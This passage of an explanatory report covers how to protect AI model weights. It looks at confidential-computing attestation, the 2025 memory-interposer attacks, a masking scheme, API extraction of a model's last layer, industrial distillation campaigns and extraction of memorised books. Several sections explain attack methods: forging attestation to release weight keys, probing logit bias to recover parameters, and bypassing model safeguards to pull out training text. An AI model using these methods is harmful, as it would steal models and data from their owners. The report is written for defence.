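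GreyNoise counted 91,403 attack sessions on its imitations of Ollama, a program for running models locally, between October 2025 and January 2026. That is roughly 750 a day across all the decoys if the count covers four full months, so the rate an ordinary server would attract depends on how many decoys there were. Many contacts are harmless in themselves. Between February and June 2026, Zenity Labs recorded tens of thousands of requests to its decoys that carried no exploit and only checked whether a server was running and which models it offered.

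The totals therefore mostly measure attackers' interest. They support the advice to keep such servers off the open internet. Microsoft found that the median time from starting a container to the first attempt to exploit it is 5.3 hours, which supports the same advice. But the totals are a poor guide to which routes of attack do the most damage. In Microsoft's data on AI workloads in Azure, malicious links made up 52 per cent of attack activity and identity and credential abuse only 10 per cent, even though one stolen administrator account can give an attacker access to all of the firm's systems. Links are more common partly because they are easy to send in bulk.

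Wiz looked for MCP servers, which connect AI models to tools and company data, and found hundreds of environments where they required no sign-in. More than a third returned real data to an anonymous caller, including one person's retirement-account balance. This is stronger evidence of exposure than a setting that looks unsafe, because Wiz tested what a stranger could obtain.

Public decoys hold no valuable weights, so they cannot be used to measure how many intruders would take a 140 GB file if they found one. The engineering firm could place a fake checkpoint beside the real ones and raise an alarm whenever anyone reads it. Only the backup software would have a legitimate reason to read it, and the firm could exempt that identity. An intruder who copied the whole bucket would set off the alarm, but one who knew which checkpoint to take would not.

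## Laboratory tests of confidential computing

The engineering firm's access controls do not work on the two machines at the utility, where the administrators can read the decrypted weights from memory. An administrator at a cloud provider, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, could do the same.

Confidential computing, which RAND's experts favoured for SL4, is the main technical answer to this problem. The processor encrypts the memory of a confidential virtual machine with keys that the host's operating system and hypervisor never hold. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a matching mode. According to Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), this mode also encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs.

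### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose the firm rebuilds its deployment at the utility around this hardware. Serving the model then takes six steps.

1. The firm encrypts the weight file, sends it to the utility and keeps the key in its own key service. Anyone who copies the file from a disk or a backup now gets nothing useful. This step says nothing about the machine that will run the model.
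2. The utility's server starts a confidential virtual machine from software that the firm supplied. As it loads, the processor records a measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The GPU starts in its confidential mode and measures its own firmware and settings.
3. The processor and the GPU each sign a report of their measurements. The signatures trace back to the manufacturers, so they show that genuine chips produced the reports, provided that nobody else has the chips' signing keys. They do not show whose building the chips are in.
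4. The firm's key service checks the signatures, compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software and rejects outdated firmware. Checking signed evidence in this way is called remote attestation. A match shows that the approved software was running at launch. It does not show that the software is free of flaws or that nobody has taken it over since.
5. The key service sends the file key in a form that only this virtual machine can open. The firm can refuse the next request, but it cannot take back a key it has already released.
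6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

The firm also has to leave remote login out of the software it supplies. If the utility's administrators could log in to the virtual machine, they would be inside the protected memory and could read the weights. Without remote login, the utility would be feeding its documents to a program that it cannot inspect while it runs. The utility could review the code beforehand, check the same fingerprint itself, and block every outgoing connection except the one to the key service.

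A vendor that installs a closed model on a customer's premises, as Google does with Gemini, could follow the same steps, with more at stake because no public version of the model exists. If the vendor requires fresh evidence at every restart, it can also end the customer's access when the contract ends. But if the customer's server restarts while its connection to the vendor is down, it cannot load the model.

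Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory after the last step. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. According to *CloakLM*, the GPU controls which programs may read its memory but stores the contents as plain text, because decrypting them at every read would be too slow. *CloakLM* is probably right, since it gives a reason and Asad and Grunseid say that they did not audit any security property. Few attackers could exploit the plain-text storage, because the memory on these GPUs sits in the same package as the processor, where it is much harder to probe than ordinary memory modules in slots.

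### Who has to be trusted

With confidential computing, the owner of the weights has to trust the chip makers instead of the host's administrators. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Customers can use the system without changing their applications, so many will adopt it without knowing how it works.

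Attestation also depends on secrets that manufacturers build into each chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. A key service that accepts only up-to-date firmware could therefore still release its key to a Milan machine that an attacker controls. A vendor could refuse to release keys to Milan machines, but some customers would then have to replace working servers.

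A failed attestation check doesn't prove tampering. NVIDIA warns that a legitimate repair, which permanently disables a faulty memory channel, can make attestation fail on its Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. The repair changes the chip's measurements, and older drivers do not recognise the change. If this happened at the utility, the model would stop and somebody at the firm would be under pressure to approve an exception. An administrator at the utility who wanted to steal the weights would also welcome an exception, so before the first failure the firm needs a way to tell a repair from tampering.

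The processor and the GPU come from different companies, so their evidence goes to two attestation services. Intel and NVIDIA offer a more convenient combined check for Intel processors with H100 GPUs. The virtual machine still passes on the GPU's report, however, so the combined check is only as reliable as the evidence about the processor.

### How much speed it costs

Published measurements of GPU confidential computing range from no detectable slowdown to a loss of more than a third. Asad and Grunseid ran each workload with protection on and off on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests on a server with one H100, rented from Google Cloud, which sells this configuration. The table shows how much protection reduced the number of tokens each server produced per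 second.

| Hardware | Model | Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified serving software | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, compressed, patched software | Up to 32 requests at once, short answers | Under 1% |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 32 requests at once, long answers | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | The same | 2.8–3.6% |
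| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once, short answers | 14% |
| Eight B200s | Two models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters | Training | 10–13% |
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15% |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |

Wang and colleagues report the last two figures as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide the difference in speed by the slower, protected speed. Their percentages show how much extra capacity an operator needs to serve the same load. If throughput falls by 17.5 per cent, the operator needs about 21 per cent more machines.

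Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown to communication rather than calculation. The processor sends the GPU a series of commands to produce each token, and protection adds about 12 microseconds to each command. In a test with a model of 9 billion parameters, protection added 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step of about 185 commands, and throughput fell by a third. When they recorded all the commands of a synthetic test as one sequence that the GPU could replay, the step took only 4 per cent longer. The 34 to 39 per cent loss had a different cause. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next, but protection forced the GPU to wait until a patch fixed the problem.

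Running a workload across several GPUs adds a second slowdown that no patch removes, because the GPUs exchange intermediate results over encrypted links. This explains why training, which exchanges a lot of data, loses 10 per cent or more of its speed. Short answers also do poorly because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt, and a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens. *EnclaveX* (2026) found on an H200 GPU that the slowdown shrinks as inputs get longer and the server processes more of them together.

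These results are less precise than they look. Asad and Grunseid's main workload on eight GPUs, with 32 simultaneous requests and long answers, lost about 1, 2.8, 3.6 and 4.8 per cent of its performance in different runs. They say single runs vary by about two percentage points either way. Their company, Confidential.ai, makes confidential-computing software, so it benefits from low figures, although they also published and explained their bad results. Neither team tested whether the protection works. Wang and colleagues had switched off Secure Boot, a check on the software that starts a machine, and do not claim that their set-up was fully secure.

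The difference between 1 and 17.5 per cent is probably due mostly to how well each team had tuned its software, though the GPU generations also differ. An organisation that only switches the mode on should expect results closer to the higher figures. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity at first and then measuring.

Neither figure would matter much to the engineering firm, whose 200 employees ask for 4,000 answers a day in total. In Wang and colleagues' test, one protected H100 running Qwen3-30B completed 0.84 requests a second at full load, or about 72,000 a day. The firm's larger model would be slower, but the firm would still have plenty of spare capacity. Starting a server would take a little longer with protection. Asad and Grunseid measured two protected speeds for copying data to a GPU, roughly 3.5 and 10 GB a second. At those speeds, loading 140 GB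 would take between 14 and 40 seconds, compared with about three seconds without protection.

Training in a protected machine would also hide the inspection reports from the cloud provider's administrators while the training job reads them. If this reduced throughput by 10 to 13 per cent, a three-day tuning run would take eight to eleven hours longer.

### The physical attacks of 2025

Three groups of experiments in 2025 broke the protection of confidential computing with an interposer, a small device placed between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. The processor encrypts everything it sends to the module, so the interposer captures only encrypted data. But the encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who sees a ciphertext repeat can sometimes work out the value it represents.

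| Attack | Access needed | Cost of the device | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue) | The motherboard of a server with DDR4, an older type of memory | Up to $1,000 | Attestation keys for SGX, Intel's protection for single programs |
| Battering RAM (KU Leuven and Birmingham) | The same | Under €50 | Reading and writing in memory that SGX protects |
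| TEE.fail (Georgia Tech, Purdue and a private company) | A server with DDR5, the current type, and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines; signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

The costs come from Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, and from the researchers. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM needs only limited access to the motherboard. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says that TEE.fail takes three minutes, presumably not counting preparation. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that an earlier estimate put such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron, to show that a hobbyist could do it.

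An attestation key is much more useful to an attacker than a partial view of memory. The researchers could observe only one of a server's many memory channels, so copying 140 GB of weights that way would be impractical. But with an Intel attestation key, an attacker can sign a report stating that a protected machine is running the approved software when no such machine exists. The firm's key service would accept the signature as genuine and send the file key, which is typically 32 bytes long. The attacker could then decrypt the whole weight file on any computer.

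Chuang and colleagues carried out the forgery against real software. They ran a chat program for language models without protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. They could also present a GPU report from someone else's computer as their own. Intel's older SGX and newer TDX use the same kind of key for attestation, so WireTap's attack on SGX also undermined attestation for TDX.

#### What the makers replied

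Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as flaws to fix. Intel says its memory encryption was never meant to withstand someone with physical access, and that it will not issue a CVE (a standard public identifier for a vulnerability). It adds that an integrity setting on its newer processors gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement about the third attack, takes the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation, for the same reason.

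Both companies had said this in their technical papers before the attacks, so neither has broken a promise. But many customers buy the technology because they do not want to trust the machine's operator, and a data-centre operator can open a server.

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a software update cannot change the encryption on existing processors. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), an older Intel design for ordinary PCs resisted such attacks by scrambling data differently at every write. Intel has discontinued that design, partly because it was slow. Chuang and colleagues add that it could protect only 512 MB of memory, while the server version had to handle up to 1 TB.

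#### Why they matter more at the utility

To use an interposer in a large public cloud, an outsider has to get into a guarded building, find the right server among thousands and open it unnoticed. The firm also has some reason to rely on the provider, which would lose many customers if it were caught attacking one. At the utility, the party the firm wants to keep out owns the room and administers the operating system, so it can switch the server off at a quiet time and work on it for as long as it needs.

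The table compares what different people could do at the utility with and without confidential computing, assuming that the firm's software allows no remote login.

| Who | Ordinary serving | Confidential serving |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who steals a disk or a backup | Gets the weights, unless the disk is encrypted | Gets an encrypted file |
| An administrator working from a desk | Can read the weights in memory | Cannot, unless the hardware or firmware has a flaw |
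| An intruder who takes over the serving program | Can read the weights | Can still read them |
| An administrator with time alone with the server | Can read the weights | Can probably obtain the key with an attack like TEE.fail |

Most of the defences proposed since the attacks suit clouds better than customers' buildings. Chuang and colleagues mention checks that a processor is in a secure cloud, and lists of individual processors that the data owner knows to be in safe places. Intel suggests that operators identify the processors they control. *TEE Anchor* builds on the same idea by having an organisation vouch for its machines. Without such a list, the firm's key service could release the key to any genuine Intel processor, including one that a thief had bought second-hand and attacked at home. A list would stop that thief but not the utility, which holds a processor on the list.

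For a vendor with a valuable closed model, the remaining options are physical: sealed cabinets, sensors that erase the keys when somebody opens the case, or its own staff on site. A firm with a lightly tuned open model could reasonably decide that none of these is worth the money. It would still benefit a good deal from confidential computing, because administrators tempted to copy a file remotely are much more common than those willing to tamper with the server's hardware.

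TEE.fail shows that a person with physical access, control of the operating system and less than $1,000 can get the keys, but not how many people have tried. None of the known leaks of model weights needed an interposer, since the people behind the LLaMA and Miqu leaks already had files they could read. If confidential computing closes the easier routes, physical attacks could become more attractive.

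### Scattering the weights in GPU memory

*CloakLM* presents a software defence against attackers outside the serving system who read GPU memory or data passing to the GPU. It assumes that the host's operating system, drivers and hypervisor are trustworthy, and that the attack comes from a neighbouring machine, another GPU on the same network, or a device on the connection between processor and GPU. The defence would not stop the utility's administrators, because they control the host. It is better suited to the firm's rented cloud servers.

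Serving software normally places a model's layers in GPU memory in order and in large unbroken stretches, so a raw copy is easy to reassemble. *CloakLM* loads the layers in a random order and scatters the weights across memory in 2 MB pages. The serving software keeps a map of where the pages are and works as before. *CloakLM* also fills the connection with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

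The researchers tested *CloakLM* on L40S GPUs with models of 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. Acting as an attacker who knew the model's design and had one correct answer to check against, they copied GPU memory with a published technique and tried to reassemble the model. They rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without *CloakLM*, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time with it. The extra traffic also increased the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

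The researchers had no hardware to listen to the connection for the second attack, so they replayed recorded traffic instead. The target was a small image classifier that chooses between two answers. The stolen copy was right about 90 per cent of the time without the defence and about 50 per cent with it, which is no better than chance. This test is weaker evidence than the first because neither the attack nor the target resembles the theft of a large language model.

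*CloakLM* had no measurable effect on the speed of answers when it rearranged memory at most once every 1,000 to 1,500 steps. Loading took 9 seconds longer for the model with 8 billion parameters and 35.5 seconds longer for the one with 30 billion. At the same rate, the firm's model would take about 80 seconds longer to load.

A failed laboratory attack proves only that one method failed in the time allowed. *CloakLM* acknowledges that attackers may adapt, and aims to make theft harder, not impossible. The engineering firm has a particular reason for caution because its model is a tuned version of a public one, and tuning usually changes most weights only slightly. A thief with the 70,000 scattered pages of the firm's file could compare each one with the published model to see where it belongs. The tests did not include an attacker who could do this. Scattering should work better for a closed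 model that is not based on a public one.

### Dividing the model between provider and client

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, a system for running a provider's model in the cloud while hiding the client's prompts and answers from the provider and the provider's weights from the client. The provider's ordinary GPUs do the calculations that use the weights. A confidential virtual machine that acts for the client does the rest, and it disguises the client's data before sending it to the GPUs.

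For example, suppose the provider's secret weights are 3 and 4 and the client's private numbers are 5 and 6. The result they need is 5 × 3 + 6 × 4 = 39.

1. During set-up, the virtual machine sends the provider a base mask, say 1 and 2. The provider multiplies it by the weights and returns 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11.
2. For each token, the virtual machine picks a secret multiplier, say 10, which turns the base into a mask of 10 and 20. It adds this to the private numbers and sends 15 and 26.
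3. The GPU returns 15 × 3 + 26 × 4 = 149.
4. The virtual machine subtracts 10 × 11 = 110 and gets 39.

The provider never sees 5 or 6. The client learns only that the first weight plus twice the second is 11, which many pairs of weights satisfy. In a real model the private numbers and the weights are large matrices, and the base mask has fewer rows than the weight matrix, so the client always has too few equations to solve for the weights.

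Huang and colleagues assume that both sides follow the rules but try to learn what they can, and they exclude physical attacks. They tested Talaria on a server with eight H800 GPUs, using models of up to 70 billion parameters. An existing attack on the intermediate numbers recovered more than 97 per cent of the tokens in a prompt without protection, and an average of 1.34 per cent with Talaria. Talaria did not change the model's answers. It was faster than two other designs that use confidential virtual machines, and its advantage grew with the number of clients. The paper shows how much slower Talaria is than ordinary serving only in graphs.

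The published method seems to have a gap. In the example, the provider knows the base mask, so it knows that the second part of every mask is twice the first. It can double the first number it received and subtract the second, which cancels the mask and leaves 2 × 15 − 26 = 4, the same as 2 × 5 − 6. The provider then has an exact relation between the private numbers, even though it doesn't know the multiplier. Huang and colleagues warn in an appendix against masks confined in this way, but a published base with too few rows always produces them. Adding rows to the base hides more from the provider but gives the client more equations about the weights. The attacks in the tests may have had a low success rate because they did not look for this cancellation, or because the tested software makes its masks differently from the published equations.

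The weights also stay secret only if the client cannot look inside its own virtual machine. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a client who collected enough pairs of private numbers and true results could solve for the weights. The provider therefore has to approve the software in the virtual machine and check it by remote attestation, which again requires trusting the chip maker.

With Talaria, the engineering firm could keep the weights on its own GPUs and remove the copy from the utility's building. The virtual machine that reads the utility's documents would then run in the firm's cloud, and the utility would have to trust that nobody there opens the server. If the firm moved that virtual machine to the utility to reassure it, the utility would physically control the one machine whose memory could reveal the weights.

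## Experiments in copying a model through its query interface

Confidential computing can hide the weight file from the people who run the machine, but a customer, an employee or a thief with a stolen key can still learn about the model from its answers. They may recover some of its exact parameters, train another model to behave like it (distillation), or get it to repeat pieces of its training data. None of these gives them the weight file, though a distilled copy can be nearly as useful to a competitor.

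### Recovering exact parameters

In the best-known experiment on parameters, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two commercial OpenAI models. The last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the largest LLaMA model, the list has 8,192 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

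A toy model with two internal numbers and a vocabulary of four tokens shows why this matters. Suppose three questions produce these scores:

- Question 1: 1, 1, 3, 4
- Question 2: 2, 1, 5, 5
- Question 3: 3, 2, 8, 9

The third row is the sum of the first two. However many questions the user asks, every new row will be a mixture of those two rows, so the internal list must have two numbers. The two rows also describe the last layer, except for an unknown two-by-two table of numbers that mixes its columns.

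Commercial interfaces returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but they let users raise or lower the chance of chosen tokens. By combining these features, Carlini and colleagues could work out the scores of the other tokens a few at a time.

The attack recovered the last layer of OpenAI's ada model for $4 and of its babbage model for $12. It also found the hidden dimension of two versions of GPT-3.5 for $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed the results. The researchers did not extract the last layer of either version, but estimated that doing so would cost about $2,000 and $8,000. They had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

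In the largest LLaMA model, the last layer holds about 262 million of 65 billion parameters, or 0.4 per cent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it, so a thief would have only a small part of the model, which cannot run on its own. The engineering firm would lose even less, because its base model is public and the attacker could download most of what the attack recovers. The exception is a firm that tunes only the last layer of a public model, because its whole secret would be in the layer that this kind of attack can reach.

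### Training a copy on the answers

Distillation trains a second model on the target's answers and does not need the target's parameters. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work that reached performance like GPT-3.5's with few resources, and describes attackers who use early answers to choose more informative questions. Distillation also works on embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching documents. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports cheap and accurate imitations of OpenAI's and Cohere's embedding models.

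A competitor could copy much of the engineering firm's model's ability to answer questions about corrosion by sending it, say, 100,000 questions. At 3 KB each, the answers would total 300 MB, which is 0.2 per cent of the size of the weight file and well under the strictest yearly limit RAND suggested for outgoing data. One of the stolen keys that Wiz tracked was used to make 36 calls a second. At that rate, collecting the answers would take 46 minutes if the firm's servers could keep up.

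The competitor would still need a base model and GPUs for training. Unlike a stolen weight file, which behaves exactly like the original model, the copy would be reliable only on questions like those it was trained on. But the competitor can choose the copy's size, so it may be cheaper to run than the original.

The number of exchanges is only a rough guide to what a copying campaign gained, because some answers are more useful for training than others. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers usually show users only a summary because the full steps are good training material. TechInformed reports that Google disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. Even a short score can be valuable, because a model in training can use it to improve. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation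 attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a marking scheme.

### The accusations against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies say the companies took billions of tokens through millions of requests, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They say the companies spread requests over developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers, and used proxy services called "transfer stations" to hide where the requests came from.

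The American developers have given more exact counts. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports the figures for Alibaba from a letter Anthropic sent to two senators in June. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* relays Bloomberg's account of a later Anthropic report on Moonshot. OpenAI's figures are from Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*.

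| Accused | Accuser | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Anthropic | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 below |
| Moonshot | Anthropic | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 below |
| All three together | Anthropic | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Anthropic | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
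| Moonshot, forwarding Kimi users' requests | Anthropic | Nearly 300,000 | 5,380 |
| A group with a core linked to Moonshot, 24 and 25 July | OpenAI | Up to 16,000 | Over 4,000 |

Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded questions from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude without telling them, and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. If so, a company that had vetted Moonshot and pasted an internal document into Kimi could have unknowingly sent it to a second company.

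Anthropic attributed the campaigns by comparing network addresses, request metadata and payment details, and says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It published its conclusions but not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify the attribution. OpenAI was more cautious, saying it could not tell whether all the operators belonged to one group, according to Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026).

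Parts of the evidence are inconsistent. NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both models came out after mid-2025, and R1 was released in early 2025, so the dates must be wrong and the list can only be right for later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for free. The OpenAI campaign peaked a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the requests at the peak cannot have helped to train that release. These problems do not clear the companies or affect Anthropic's counts, but the advisory is less careful than it sounds.

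The counts also do not measure how much of a Chinese model's ability came from copying. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to 26 billion tokens. That is small compared with the trillions that developers use for initial training, but very large for the later stage that teaches a model to reason or write code. Settling the question would require training a second model without the disputed data. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence when US officials made a similar accusation about Kimi K3 in July.

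#### Whether distillation is theft

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral, common technique and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that Moonshot declined to comment, and National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’* reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI did not immediately respond.

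Both sides agree that distillation is ordinary practice, and Anthropic says leading laboratories routinely distil their own models. They disagree about permission. The American companies' terms forbid using their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. Its strongest complaint is therefore about false accounts and broken contracts. "Theft" is harder to justify, because nobody broke into a server or took a file. OpenAI says Moonshot did not hack its systems or access stored chats.

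Anthropic is also an awkward plaintiff because music publishers are suing it for copying song lyrics to train Claude, which it argues was fair use. It benefits if policymakers believe that Chinese progress is mostly copied, since it supports limits on chip exports to China and cites distillation as a reason to keep them. For the engineering firm, the label matters less than the written contract, which should forbid customers from training models on the answers, since the firm may have no other claim against a customer that does.

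### Recovering training data

Models memorise some of their training text, and users can sometimes extract it word for word. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book, asked them repeatedly to continue, and measured how much of the book came back in long, nearly identical passages. For the first Harry Potter novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8 per cent and Grok 3 returned 70.3 per cent without the researchers bypassing their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned up to 95.8 per cent of a book after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 returned 4 per cent before refusing to continue.

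Those models are now old, and famous books are an easy target because their text appears many times in training data. An inspection report appears once, or a few times if the engineers missed some duplicates. Standard clauses and clients' names, which recur in thousands of reports, are at greater risk than a single measurement. The researchers could also check each passage against the printed book, whereas a competitor who got a plausible report out of the firm's model could not easily tell whether it came from the training data or was made up.

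Questioning the model is less useful to a thief than stealing the dataset, which contains every report intact. It is also less useful than stealing the weights, because a thief with the file can make unlimited attempts without being refused or logged. The firm could measure its own exposure before release by adding a few invented reports to the tuning data and trying to extract them.

### How well the defences work

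#### Limits on accounts

Rate limits catch a single heavy user, but they did little against the campaigns in the table, whose operators had thousands of accounts. Alibaba's alleged total averages about 26 exchanges per account per day over 45 days, compared with 20 per day for each of the engineering firm's employees. Accounts that Anthropic banned during the campaign must have been busier while they were active, but a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also have stopped ordinary customers. In the two days that OpenAI described, the average was no more than four requests per user.

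Closing accounts helps only briefly. Just Security notes that new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours, and Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. Stricter identity checks should make each replacement more expensive, but nobody has published a before-and-after comparison.

Looking for patterns across accounts has had better results. Anthropic looks for many accounts that send variations of the same prompt or share a payment method, and it detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. By then, Anthropic had answered millions of its questions. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI took until 28 July to shut down a campaign that began on 1 July. These are only the campaigns that companies noticed and chose to announce.

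#### Restricting or altering the answers

Removing information from answers is the defence with the clearest test results. With token probabilities available, Carlini and colleagues needed a quarter of a query to recover each score. Without them, their best method needed 3.7 queries, about 15 times as many. It still worked because users could adjust the probability of individual tokens. All the attacks they describe rely on that adjustment, so removing it would stop them, but some legitimate software also uses it. Adding random noise to the scores would also work, but it makes the answers less useful. Neither step protects against distillation, which needs only the text.

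The US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further options, such as limiting the depth of reasoning or moving suspects to a weaker model without telling them. The agencies do not report testing any of these measures, but they say the Chinese companies already check answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

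A provider that gives worse answers to suspected distillers would also give them to some honest customers. If a provider had a million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent accounts used for distillation, and its detector caught 90 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would flag 22,500 distillers and 9,750 honest customers. About three in ten of those flagged would be honest customers, who would not know why their results had become worse.

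#### Watermarks

A provider can also slightly bias its model's word choices in a secret pattern that readers cannot see but a statistical test can detect. This watermark can survive distillation. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues trained models on watermarked instructions and detected traces of the watermark even when only 5 per cent of the training text carried it, with a false-alarm probability below one in 100,000.

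A watermark is useful evidence for a lawsuit, but it does not prevent copying. Rewriting the answers with another model before training on them would probably weaken the watermark. Zhao and colleagues conclude that every kind of defence they reviewed, including watermarks, has limitations, and that protecting a model without making it worse remains difficult.

### When the customer runs the interface

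The engineering firm can do most of this in its own cloud. It has 200 known employees, each with their own sign-in, and it logs every question. If someone checks the log, a sudden run of 100,000 questions about corrosion would stand out against the usual 4,000 a day.

The firm has no such view of the utility, whose administrators run the machines and can bypass a rate limit or delete a log. Without confidential computing, they have little reason to copy the model by questioning it, since they can read the weight file. Once confidential computing protects the file, questioning the model becomes the easiest way left to copy it. A protected H100 answered about 72,000 questions a day in Wang and colleagues' test, so a server of that speed could produce 100,000 answers in a day and a half. The answers could all stay in the building, where the firm's egress limits would not register them.

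Vendors of closed models face a larger version of this problem. Anthropic's detection depends on seeing prompts and network addresses across many accounts, but according to Amazon, model providers cannot see customers' prompts in AWS AI Factories. A vendor that promises this privacy gives up the method that has caught the most distillation, unless the operator of the machines looks for patterns on its behalf. Physical access adds some narrower risks. Zhao and colleagues cite attacks that use electromagnetic signals or memory timing to learn about a model on a device outside the data centre.

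The firm can recover some control by putting the rate limit inside the software it supplies for the confidential virtual machine. The utility could not change that limit without altering the software's fingerprint, and the key service would then refuse to release the key. The software should return only plain text and should not let users adjust the probability of individual tokens. It could also send the firm a signed daily count of questions, without their content, and the firm could make the next key release depend on receiving it. Without this check, an administrator could reset the counter by restarting the machine.

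Counting queries would reveal a bulk collection at night but not a slow one. If the utility's staff normally ask 2,000 questions a day, another 300 a day would be hard to notice and would add up to about 110,000 in a year.

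## Studies of which controls go with fewer breaches

A laboratory test or a case report can show that a control blocks one kind of attack. To find out whether organisations that use the control suffer fewer breaches, researchers also need data on organisations that had no breaches, and much of that data comes from insurers.

In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 such studies, 11 from industry and seven from academia. They accepted a study only if its data came from real systems exposed to real attackers, if it tested security controls, procedures or technologies, and if its outcome mattered to the whole organisation, such as an insurance claim rather than an antivirus program's success at recognising particular files. They excluded studies from before 2017 because the threats had changed since then, notably through ransomware.

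The 18 studies contained 128 variables, each with a number for the link between a control and an outcome. Woods and Seymour did not average these numbers into one estimate, as medical reviewers often do, because the studies measured different things in different ways. Some counted insurance claims, IBM's study added up the cost of breaches, and several academic studies counted infected computers, many of which never cost their owners anything. The studies also measured different controls, with one asking companies whether they used hardening (applying secure settings to every system) and another counting open ports (the numbered channels through which outside computers can connect). Woods and Seymour therefore grouped similar controls and looked for those that repeatedly ranked near the top across studies. This orders the controls by importance but does not estimate how much risk each one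 removes.

They declare no conflict of interest in their article. The acknowledgements of a Geneva Association (2026) report on cyber insurance list both of them under Coalition, an insurer whose claims report is among the 18 studies. However, the main conclusions do not favour any insurance product, since a company can close a port or install an update without buying anything.

### Attack surface, patching and monitoring

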